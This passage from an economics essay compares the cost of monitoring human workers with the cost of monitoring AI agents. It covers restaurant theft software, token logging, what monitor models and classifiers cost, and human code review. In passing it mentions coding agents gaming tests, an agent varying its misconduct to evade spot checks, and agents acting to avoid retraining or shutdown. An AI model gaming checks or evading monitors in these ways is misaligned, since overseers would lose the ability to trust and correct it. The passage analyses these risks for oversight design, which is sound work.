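| Total revenue | $43,697 | +$2,975 (about 7%) |

The reduction in identified theft is worth only about $1,250 a year, so the case for the software depends on the increase in revenue. If drinks earn a 60% margin, the low end of the usual range, the extra drink sales alone add about $556 a week in profit, or $29,000 a year, which is enough that most restaurants would pay for the software.

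Revenue rose more than a hundred times as much as identified theft fell. Theft that the software couldn't detect may have made up most of the total and also declined, or waiters who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips, which rose slightly as a percentage of the bill. The published version of *Cleaning House* considers further explanations, including that staff felt more closely watched in general. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Pierce and colleagues randomly reassigned the installation dates 60 times, they found no effect on revenue close to the real one. They could not separate hidden theft from extra effort as clearly. The distinction matters because extra effort would mean that monitoring had changed the waiters' jobs as well as recovering the restaurant's own money.

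Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Managers rarely fired the thieves. They told the researchers that training new staff was expensive, that they would have had to replace a large part of the workforce, and that accusations caused resentment. Many told the staff about the software instead. Waiters with a record of suspected theft left more often, but seldom in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that they quit rather than being fired.

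This fits deterrence, but not its cheapest form, in which an employer checks rarely and punishes severely. Pierce and colleagues note that firms seldom use that strategy. Dismissing staff also costs the employer money, so they may reasonably doubt that it will happen. The restaurants relied on frequent, inexpensive detection and mild consequences.

#### Computers in trucks

Truck drivers are harder to monitor than waiters. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) explain that a trucking company traditionally knew little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. A driver could speed, take a long break and still arrive on schedule, but speeding put extra wear on the engine. One remedy was to use drivers who owned their trucks, since they paid for the wear. But those drivers could refuse a return load, which made it harder for the company to keep the trucks full.

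Trucking companies could also monitor drivers with on-board computers. In 1992, a recorder that logged speed, braking and fuel use cost about $500. A system that also transmitted the truck's location cost $3,000 to $4,000, or about $150 a month to lease. If a $500 recorder lasts five years and the truck makes 250 trips a year, recording costs 40 cents a trip, not counting the time spent reading the data.

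Using US Census surveys from 1987 and 1992, Baker and Hubbard found that driver ownership of trucks declined as companies adopted the computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and rest. Trucks with computers also used less fuel, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks. This second comparison is more telling, because the difference should not depend so much on who owned the truck if the whole explanation were that careful companies both buy computers and train their drivers well.

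Some of the effect of the trucks' computers came from better scheduling rather than from monitoring drivers. A companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that features for checking on drivers encouraged shippers to use their own trucks, while features for scheduling encouraged them to use outside carriers. Counting all the gains as a return on monitoring would therefore overstate what monitoring achieved.

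Monitoring can also change the behaviour of highly skilled staff. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe tested monitoring, feedback, targets and donations to good causes as rewards in an eight-month experiment with airline captains. They found that monitoring and targets were particularly effective. Airliners already record how captains fly, so the airline did not need an observer in each cockpit.

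### What supervisors cost

Where no machine keeps a record, the main expense is a supervisor's time. If a supervisor earns *m* times a worker's pay, looks after *n* workers (the "span of control") and spends a share *t* of her time monitoring them, monitoring costs *mt*/*n* of the workers' pay. Suppose she earns one and a half times as much as they do and spends a fifth of her time on monitoring:

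| Workers per supervisor | Supervisor's pay as a share of theirs | Part spent on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 15% | 3% |
| 15 | 10% | 2% |

Supervisors need supervision too, but this adds little. If every level has ten people per supervisor and the same pay ratio between supervisors and the people they supervise, all the levels together raise the 3% to about 3.5%.

The hardest number to estimate is *t*, because pay records show how many supervisors a firm has but not how they divide their time. Supervisors also train people, plan shifts and deal with complaints, so counting their whole salary as monitoring would overstate its cost fivefold in this example.

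### Costs outside the wage bill

Monitoring one part of a job can make workers perform worse in another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and varied both the monitoring and the penalties for mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring had no effect on theft.

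Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, warn that monitoring with strict punishment can reduce productivity and damage morale. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined dozens of studies and found that electronic monitoring increases stress, with no evidence that it improves performance on average. That average covers many different systems, so it is compatible with large gains in restaurants that had a theft problem, but it makes those restaurants a poor basis for predicting monitoring's effect in an ordinary office.

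Stress and resentment cost an employer money when they lead workers to quit. If monitoring causes one extra worker in 50 to quit each year and a replacement costs $5,000 to recruit and train, the added turnover costs the firm $100 a year per monitored worker. In the restaurants, those who left were disproportionately the suspected thieves, but an office that reads everyone's messages may lose honest employees who value their privacy and can easily find other jobs.

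The law also limits what an employer may watch. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him for sending them at work. It did so partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers therefore have to pay for notices, legal advice and sometimes negotiations with staff representatives before they start monitoring.

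### Why one more check is cheap in some jobs and expensive in others

Jobs are cheapest to monitor when the work already leaves a record. A restaurant's till records who sold each drink, so software can check another waiter's sales at almost no extra cost. A home carer's visits leave no comparable record. Her employer can confirm that she arrived, but to find out whether she was kind or careful, it must ask the client or send a second person, and observing each additional visit costs about as much as observing the last.

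A record is useful only if it separates one person's work from another's. In Alchian and Demsetz's example of workers loading cargo together, even a perfectly accurate scale would not show how much each person contributed. Someone has to watch them work, though watching two loaders costs little more than watching one.

How soon a fault shows also matters. A wrong refund may bring a complaint the same week, while a badly built wall can stand for years before it cracks. The builder may have retired by then, which would make the threat of dismissal useless, so the employer has to inspect the wall while it is being built.

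Work is most expensive to check when the checker has to repeat it. A reviewer can compare a refund with the courier's record in three minutes. But if a junior lawyer spends ten hours searching for relevant cases and reports that there are none, a senior lawyer can't confirm that by reading the report. She would have to search again, and since her time costs more, the check could cost more than the original work.

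## What it costs when software monitors AI

Like a restaurant's till, an AI agent can leave a record of nearly everything it does, because it works by exchanging text with a program. Other software can then read that record. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list monitoring compliance among the tasks that AI agents could do at very low marginal cost, though they do not put a price on it. The argument that AI is cheap to monitor at the margin has five premises:

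1. A firm can record everything an AI system does at almost no cost.
2. Another model can read the record for a fraction of what the work cost.
3. A monitor that someone builds once serves every copy of the system.
4. Once someone finds a fault, its owner can fix it in every copy.
5. Monitoring does not hurt an AI system's morale or raise its wages.

### Keeping the record

AI companies measure and bill text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026), a paper on shortening the text that agents reread, reports that an ordinary agent used an average of 2.69 million tokens per task. Of these, 2.60 million were text the model had already processed, because the program sends the conversation to the model again at every step, as in the refund example. About 49,000 were new input, which leaves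 roughly 40,000 for the model's output.

A full record of such a session therefore needs about 90,000 tokens, or 360 kilobytes at the four bytes per token that Anthropic's *Pricing* implies for web pages. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists searchable file storage at $0.10 per gigabyte per day, so keeping the record for six months would cost about 0.6 cents. A firm that saved every request in full would pay about 18 cents, because each request repeats almost everything before it.

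Many firms keep no record of the content of their AI sessions, even though it would cost them little. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied about 400 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. Over six weeks, the company's internal gateway logged the time, model and number of tokens for 3.1 million calls to coding agents. The data did not show what each call was for, so the researchers could not tell which calls had led to finished code. They report that AI companies do not share the content of sessions by default and that few firms record it themselves.

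Privacy is one good reason not to record it. The shop's log would hold its customers' addresses and complaints, and an engineer's sessions may contain passwords or unreleased code. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of it. A firm can reduce this risk by removing names and keys before storage, letting people open only the sessions that software flags, and deleting the rest after a fixed period. But deletion prevents later searches like the one in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

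Even a complete log can show only that the agent issued a refund, not whether the parcel came.

### The price of one reading

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, does a task of the average size above. At list prices in November 2026, the repeated input costs $0.52, the new input $0.24 and the output $0.80, for a total of $1.56. The AI company charges much less for repeated input because it keeps the processed text ready for reuse, which is called caching.

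A monitor can skip the repeats. It reads the 90,000 new tokens once and, say, writes a 1,000-token note on what it found:

| Model that reads the session | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one reading | Share of the $1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $0.10 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.19 | 12% |
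| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.38 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.76 | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.95 | 61% |

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between their models are approximate. Still, "a fraction of the cost" can mean anything from under 1% to more than half, depending on how capable the monitor has to be. A cheap model may be enough to detect that an agent opened a forbidden website, but judging whether a change to complex software hides a flaw may require a monitor as capable as the model that wrote the change.

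Token counts alone understate the cost of having a monitor read agents' work. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) found 13 million tokens of new content in about 186 million tokens of agents' work, or 7%. In the example above, new text is 3% of the total, but having Opus 5.5 read it costs 24% as much as the work itself, because the text the monitor skips was the cheapest per token.

The cost also varies widely between sessions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on fixing problems in real software and found that one run could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another on the same task. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than mid-priced ones, and their agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The sessions that most need a monitor may therefore be among the longest to read.

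Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. Reading a 110,000-token session in one piece would cost about 5.8 cents, while reading it in two halves would cost only 1.2 cents. But a monitor that reads the halves separately could miss a pattern that runs across both.

### Checking before each action

To block a bad action, the monitor has to read the session so far before the action runs. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions and the monitor writes a 100-token verdict on each. Even with caching, these checks would cost about $1 with Opus 5.5, or 64% of the cost of the agent's work. With Haiku 5.5, they would cost about 4 cents.

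If each check takes two seconds, the 50 checks add 100 seconds. Few people would notice that in an hour of programming work, but a customer in a chat window would notice four extra seconds for two tool calls. A firm can limit both the cost and the delay by checking only actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

Some actions have to wait longer, for example until a person has reviewed them. Anthropic does not charge for running time while an agent it hosts waits for someone to confirm an action, but its cheaper form of caching expires after five minutes. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer near the end of the session, Opus 5.5 has to process up to 90,000 tokens again, which costs about 45 cents, more than a full reading by the same model.

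### What developers report for their classifiers

A classifier that looks for one kind of harm can use much less computing than a model that reads for anything suspicious. Anthropic has published overhead figures for two generations of classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's web summary of the work describes this increase as not statistically significant.

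*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then reduced the computing needed for monitoring. The company first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, which worked better but needed 50% more computing than the old system. It then put a smaller classifier in front to screen everything and pass on about 10% of the traffic. This smaller classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining computing.

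In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway while producing text. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small model needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

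| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system costs 3.5% as much as the older one. If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

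The company's reported 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates what the new design achieved. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a version of the older design that refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At 10 million requests a day, 0.05% still means 5,000 refusals.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, reports that probes outperformed language models as monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases the probes were least certain about to a language model reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide.

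These savings depend on access to the model's internal activations. The estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) assumes that obtaining them takes no extra computation. That is reasonable for the company serving the model, but a shop that rents access to a hosted model receives only text. The shop has to pay for another model to read that text, at prices like those in the earlier table. Anthropic's classifiers wouldn't help the shop much either, because they look for content about weapons and would ignore a false claim about a parcel.

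### One monitor for every copy

An AI company has to pay a fixed cost to build and test a monitor, but the same monitor can then cover another thousand copies of the model. For the 2026 system, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the classifiers. At $100 an hour, this testing alone would have cost about $174,000.

A company that handles 10 million requests a day would spread the cost of testing over 3.65 billion requests a year, or about 0.005 cents each. A shop with 36,000 refunds a year would pay $4.82 per refund for the same amount of testing. The shop would more likely buy a monitor from a firm that serves many shops, or test its own much less.

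Fixed costs also recur. Anthropic's testers found two kinds of attack that the 2025 classifiers handled badly, so the company had to redesign and retest its system within about a year. A probe reads one particular model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe. Training one is fairly easy. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their examples and found that more did not help. Retesting may cost more than training the new probe.

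Sharing one monitor also means sharing its blind spots. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful sessions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful sessions get past both. If they miss the same sessions, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds cost without catching anything more. The same problem arises between a monitor and the agent it watches, because two models from one developer may have learned the same mistaken rule, and the monitor would then approve actions it should stop.

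Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that combining different kinds of monitor helps. On attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run. But these tests involved people trying to misuse a model, so they are weaker evidence about an agent's own faults, which the probe might miss for the same reason that the agent commits them.

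A firm can also use a monitor from a different developer. Having GPT-6.1 Sol read a session by Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 19 cents, half as much as having Opus 5.5 read it, but the firm then has to send its customers' text to a second company.

### Fixing a fault in every copy

When a shop changes its refund program, the new rule applies to all its agent's sessions from the next request on, whereas a restaurant that wants to stop a trick at the till has to persuade every waiter. Hadfield and Koh list this as one difference between AI agents and people, since a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents.

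Copies also share faults that nobody has found yet. Imagine a shop with 100 clerks, each with a 1% chance of misreading a new refund rule and paying out $1,000 by mistake. The shop's expected loss is $1,000, and any loss will usually come from one or two clerks. If 100 copies of one model handle the refunds instead, they may all read the rule the same way. The expected loss is still $1,000, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $100,000 at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that such mistakes do not average out. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

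Making a repair also takes longer than copying it. Somebody has to work out what caused the fault. The shop can change its own program and instructions but not a hosted model. The developer can retrain the model but must then test whether the change has created new faults. People who have downloaded an earlier version of an open-weight model get the repair only if they choose to install it.

### Whether sampling deters an AI system

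An employer can deter a clerk from stealing by checking only a small sample of the clerk's work, because a clerk who is caught can be dismissed. Would spot checks deter an AI agent in the same way?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, treats such agents much as economists treat employees. In his model, a designer rewards each agent according to a noisy measure of what the whole team produces, and the agents choose how much effort to make. A supervising agent can make the measure more accurate, at a cost. The best reward per unit of measured output is

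*q* / (1 + *rcN*/*m*),

where *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is how much the agents dislike risk, *c* is how costly effort is to them, *N* is the noise in the measure and *m* is what the supervisor spends on monitoring. If *rcN* is 1, tripling the monitoring from 1 to 3 raises the best reward from half of *q* to three quarters, and the agents work 50% harder. Monitoring pays here because it makes rewards more reliable.

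Ray also assumes that noise in the measure grows faster than the team. If it grows with the square of the team's size, doubling the number of agents quadruples what a supervisor must spend to keep the measure equally accurate. Each additional agent then costs more to monitor than the last, contrary to the idea that one monitor serves every copy at a constant price. Separate logs for each agent would avoid part of the problem, since the supervisor wouldn't have to infer an agent's work from the team's total.

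The model's results depend on AI agents responding to rewards and penalties, which Ray assumes and leaves to later research to test. He justifies the agents' dislike of risk by suggesting that a very low payoff might use up an agent's budget and make it power down. That reasoning applies to agents designed to run on their own budgets. The refund agent has no budget, and the shop pays to run it whether or not it makes mistakes.

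Penalties shape a model during training, but its parameters usually stay fixed between rounds of training, so a penalty in one session of use teaches it nothing for the next. The prospect of retraining or shutdown could still deter an agent that expected it and acted to avoid it. However, Hadfield and Koh observe that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, which makes it hard to know what it would count as a loss. Designers would need deterrence only if they had failed to build an agent that does not shirk, and in that case they may not know which threat would work.

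Unless there is evidence otherwise, a firm should assume that checking a sample of an agent's work catches some errors but doesn't deter the agent from making others. Suppose an agent issues 20,000 refunds a year and gets 400 wrong. A random check of 5% of the refunds would find about 20 of those errors and miss the other 380.

Being able to fix every copy can make up for much of this, but only when faults repeat. The table below covers the case where reviewers recognise every fault they see and the shop immediately removes its cause.

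| Causes behind the 400 faults | Faults from each cause | Faults that still happen | Faults prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 320 |
| 40 | 10 | 321 | 79 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0 |

If all the faults have one cause, the first one the sample catches is on average the twentieth to occur, and repairing it prevents the rest. Repairing a caught fault prevents no others if every fault is different. An agent that deliberately varied its misconduct, or a fraudster who tried a new story each time, would come close to this second case, shown in the last row.

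In those cases the shop needs to check everything. Haiku 5.5 could read all 20,000 refund sessions for less than $200 a year, even if each were as long as the programming session above. Low prices can therefore partly replace the deterrence that works on employees. However, a monitor this cheap may miss subtle faults, and it will raise false alarms that somebody has to examine.

Deterrence still works on the people behind an agent. A customer who lies to the refund agent, or a shop owner who instructs it to cheat, has an account or money to lose and may not know which sessions someone will check.

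### Morale and wages

An AI agent does not quit if a firm reads its messages, and the firm does not have to pay it extra as an incentive to keep its job. A firm may pay more for a stronger model, but it is paying for greater capability rather than a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes.

Many agents work closely with an employee, however, so a record of the agent's session includes every question she asked, even the ones that make her look ignorant. Agarwal and colleagues report that some organisations already evaluate engineers by how many tokens their agents use. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and there are scattered reports of staff elsewhere inflating their usage.

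Token counts are also a poor guide to what people produce. In JetBrains data, heavy users' token counts were 39 to 240 times those of light users in weeks with similar numbers of commits (saved changes to code). An engineer who expects her manager to judge her by the agent's log may avoid asking for help, or use a private account that the firm cannot monitor.

A firm can limit this problem by using the logs to find the agent's faults and keeping the logs out of staff appraisals, if employees believe that it does so. The firm avoids the problem entirely only where an agent works without a person, such as an agent that checks stock levels overnight.

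## What it costs when people check AI work

People still have to examine the alarms that software monitors raise and judge whatever the software can't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this work will limit how much AI anyone can use safely. AI keeps getting cheaper to run, but checking its work still takes an experienced person and often a long wait to see how things turned out. They expect firms to respond by using more and more unchecked AI work.

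### A falling cost and a stubborn one

Catalini and colleagues rank all the tasks in an economy from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task two costs. In the simplest version of their model, these are:

- cost to automate = *i*/*K*
- cost to verify = *wt*/*S*

Here *i* is the task's rank, and *K* combines the available computing power with the knowledge that AI can reuse. *w* is the wage, *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. For a programming error that the computer rejects, *t* is milliseconds, and for an investment in a new company, it is years.

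A firm uses AI for a task if that costs less than the wage. It pays for a check if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend. This gives four groups of tasks:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI costs more than the wage | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

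For example, suppose AI is cheaper than people for the easiest 40% of tasks, and firms can afford to check the easiest 30%. AI then does 10% of all tasks unchecked, which is a quarter of its work. If computing power doubles, AI does 80% of tasks, but firms can still afford to check only 30%. Unchecked work rises to half of all tasks and more than 60% of AI's work.

People may also become worse at checking AI work. Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, which AI tends to take over first. In the model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so halving people's practice eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of a check.

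There is some evidence that using AI can weaken people's expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with programmers who were learning to use a new library (a collection of ready-made code). Using AI made the programmers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average it saved them no significant time. But learning one library is a small part of a career, so the experiments can't show how much expertise a profession would lose.

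More experienced checkers don't necessarily lower the cost of checking, because they work faster but charge more. If a checker works twice as fast but earns three times the hourly wage, each check costs 50% more.

Experts who check AI's work also produce corrections that firms can use to train the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" and consider it a threat to expertise. But the same corrections could train a better monitor, which would make checking cheaper.

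### Whether a person has to do the checking

The claim that people are the bottleneck is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once software can measure whether work passes it, as with a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of code). Only checks that people must do are left as verification, so no automated check, however good, could refute the claim in this form. It would be more useful to know how much checking people still have to do and whether that amount is shrinking, but the model doesn't measure either.

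A press release about the research, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), says biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI's work. The paper's formula is less strict, since better records can shorten the wait and training can add experience. If the shop gets a courier's photo confirming delivery the same evening, instead of waiting two weeks for a complaint, *t* falls from 14 days to about half a day, and the check costs 1/28 as much under the formula.

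But the reviewer spends three minutes on the refund either way. Catalini and colleagues' cost to verify includes both the reviewer's working time and the risk of being responsible for an undiscovered error. That makes sense for an insurer, but it isn't comparable with the price of having a model read a log.

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples, and accept that people can safely use AI for such tasks without understanding how it works.

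Automated software tests can be cheap to run, but they are less dependable. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in a well-known programming benchmark, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them. On a different set of very long programming tasks, agents tried to game the tests in 13.8% of attempts.

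A second AI model used as a checker may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Catalini and colleagues represent this problem with a penalty that makes AI drift further from what people want when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large but don't measure it, so their warning about false confidence is only a plausible hypothesis.

### What reviewers find and what they miss

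When people check AI work, their accuracy matters as much as their cost. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, read its log, look at screenshots and take over the browser. These are the results, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults:

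| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

About half of the results were wrong even though a person was there to correct them. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so this is not a normal failure rate for agents. But a reviewer with plenty of information can still miss a mistake. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

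In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, more with a summary based on citations, and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a tidy account of the process can lead people to miss a mistake in one of its steps.

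For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. They reported its effects as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

- Participants found errors faster (−0.65).
- Their accuracy barely changed (0.18).
- When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

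The interface made checking faster without noticeably improving accuracy, though twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. A firm that tracked only review time would count the interface as a success.

The studies also support the view that people have to do some of the checking. While the agent worked, participants often changed their minds about what a correct result was. A monitor can compare the result with the original request, but only the person who made the request knows whether they now want something different.

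### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies offer evidence on a larger scale because they already record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

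| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The company was accepting or rejecting roughly nine times as many changes without human review, much as Catalini and colleagues would predict. But the number of changes with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so human reviewers were doing more work even though they covered a smaller share of the changes.

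The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. But a reviewer may also approve a change without comment because she read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so these figures don't show how much attention she paid.

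He et al. found no sign that the missing reviews had let more serious faults into the product, which suggests those reviews had not been catching many. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written change, the change's author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature for the same code collection.

This is the best evidence against the argument that human checking is indispensable. Either the skipped reviews would have caught little, or AI reviewers caught most of what people would have caught. AI reviewed at least half of the changes that no person reviewed. The second explanation would do more damage to Catalini and colleagues' argument, because software would have replaced people as the checker.

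He and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, and a growing volume of new work makes reversals look rarer. The study's measures also miss security incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Catalini and colleagues worry most about faults that take years to appear, so less than a year of data after the goal was announced can't settle the question. A longer study that counted security flaws and repair costs would be a better test.

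Other evidence suggests that a shortage of checking can delay work as well as let unchecked work through. Bhati describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to smaller gains in speed at review, testing and other later stages. Weak demand for more releases could also explain part of it.

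AI reviewers haven't clearly made reviewing code more manageable for people. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI review and less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This could be because the most overloaded teams are the quickest to adopt AI review. The paper also describes StrongDM, a company that avoids the problem by forbidding human review of its agents' code.

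#### How long a review takes

According to Bhati, a developer at Google spends an average of about 60 minutes actively working on a code change between sending it for review and submitting it. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $100 per change, not counting the reviewer's time.

By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per change. The two companies differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the time people spend around a review can cost several times as much as the AI that wrote the code.

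He and colleagues also found that reviews took about 12% longer after a developer started using AI. They measured elapsed time, which includes waiting, so the figure does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

### When a check is worth its price

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. If she gives it to AI, the expected cost is

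*A* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*dR*,

where *A* is the cost of running the AI, *V* is the cost of the check and *p* is the chance that the AI is right. *d* is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, and *R* is the cost of having a person redo the task.

If each error that gets through causes a loss *L*, the residual loss adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* to the expected cost.

For an illustrative task, assume that running the AI costs $2, a full check costs $40 and redoing the task costs $100. Assume also that the AI is right 90% of the time, that a full check catches every error and that the redone work is always right. None of these figures comes from a study. The expected costs are then:

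- Unchecked: 2 + 0.1*L*
- Checked: 2 + 40 + 0.1 × 100 = $52

The two are equal when *L* is $500, so checking pays only if a missed error costs more than that. With a redo that always succeeds, checking pays when

*L* > *R* + *V*/((1 − *p*)*d*).

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Assumption changed | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
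|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| A check costs $10 | $200 |
| A redo is right 90% of the time | $556 |
| A check catches half of the errors | $900 |
| The AI is right 99% of the time | $4,100 |

The last row shows that unchecked work can grow for a harmless reason. As AI improves, each check finds fewer errors, so a sensible firm checks less. The firm could still go wrong if the remaining errors were the most expensive ones, because *L* would then rise as the error rate fell.

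Even with a full check every time, using AI costs about half the $100 a person would charge for the task. The saving disappears only if a check costs more than $88. A three-minute look at a refund costs far less than that, but repeating a junior lawyer's search for relevant cases could easily cost more.

#### Who decides whether to check

Often the employee decides whether to check the AI's work, but the firm bears most of the loss if she doesn't. Suppose checking and redoing the work cost her an average of $50 in time and effort per task, and skipping the check raises the chance of a missed error by 10 percentage points. A missed error costs her the equivalent of $200 in reputation and costs the firm $2,000. If she skips the check, she saves $50 of effort and adds only $20 to her expected loss, but the firm's expected loss rises by $200. Even if the firm pays for her time and so saves the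 $50, it is worse off by an average of $150 per task.

Huang and colleagues find that workers' choices about how much to delegate to AI can change abruptly. In their basic model, a worker's payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as she gives more tasks to AI, so she does best by delegating either everything or nothing. One employee may therefore check the AI's work while another, with almost the same ability to spot errors, accepts whatever it produces.

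They also find that a better AI system can make some employees less valuable to their employer. An employee who used to do a task carefully may hand it to the AI once the system is good enough for her purposes, and stop checking the results. Employees who are good at finding errors tend to become more valuable, because they can use AI without letting its mistakes through.

### The same task under three arrangements

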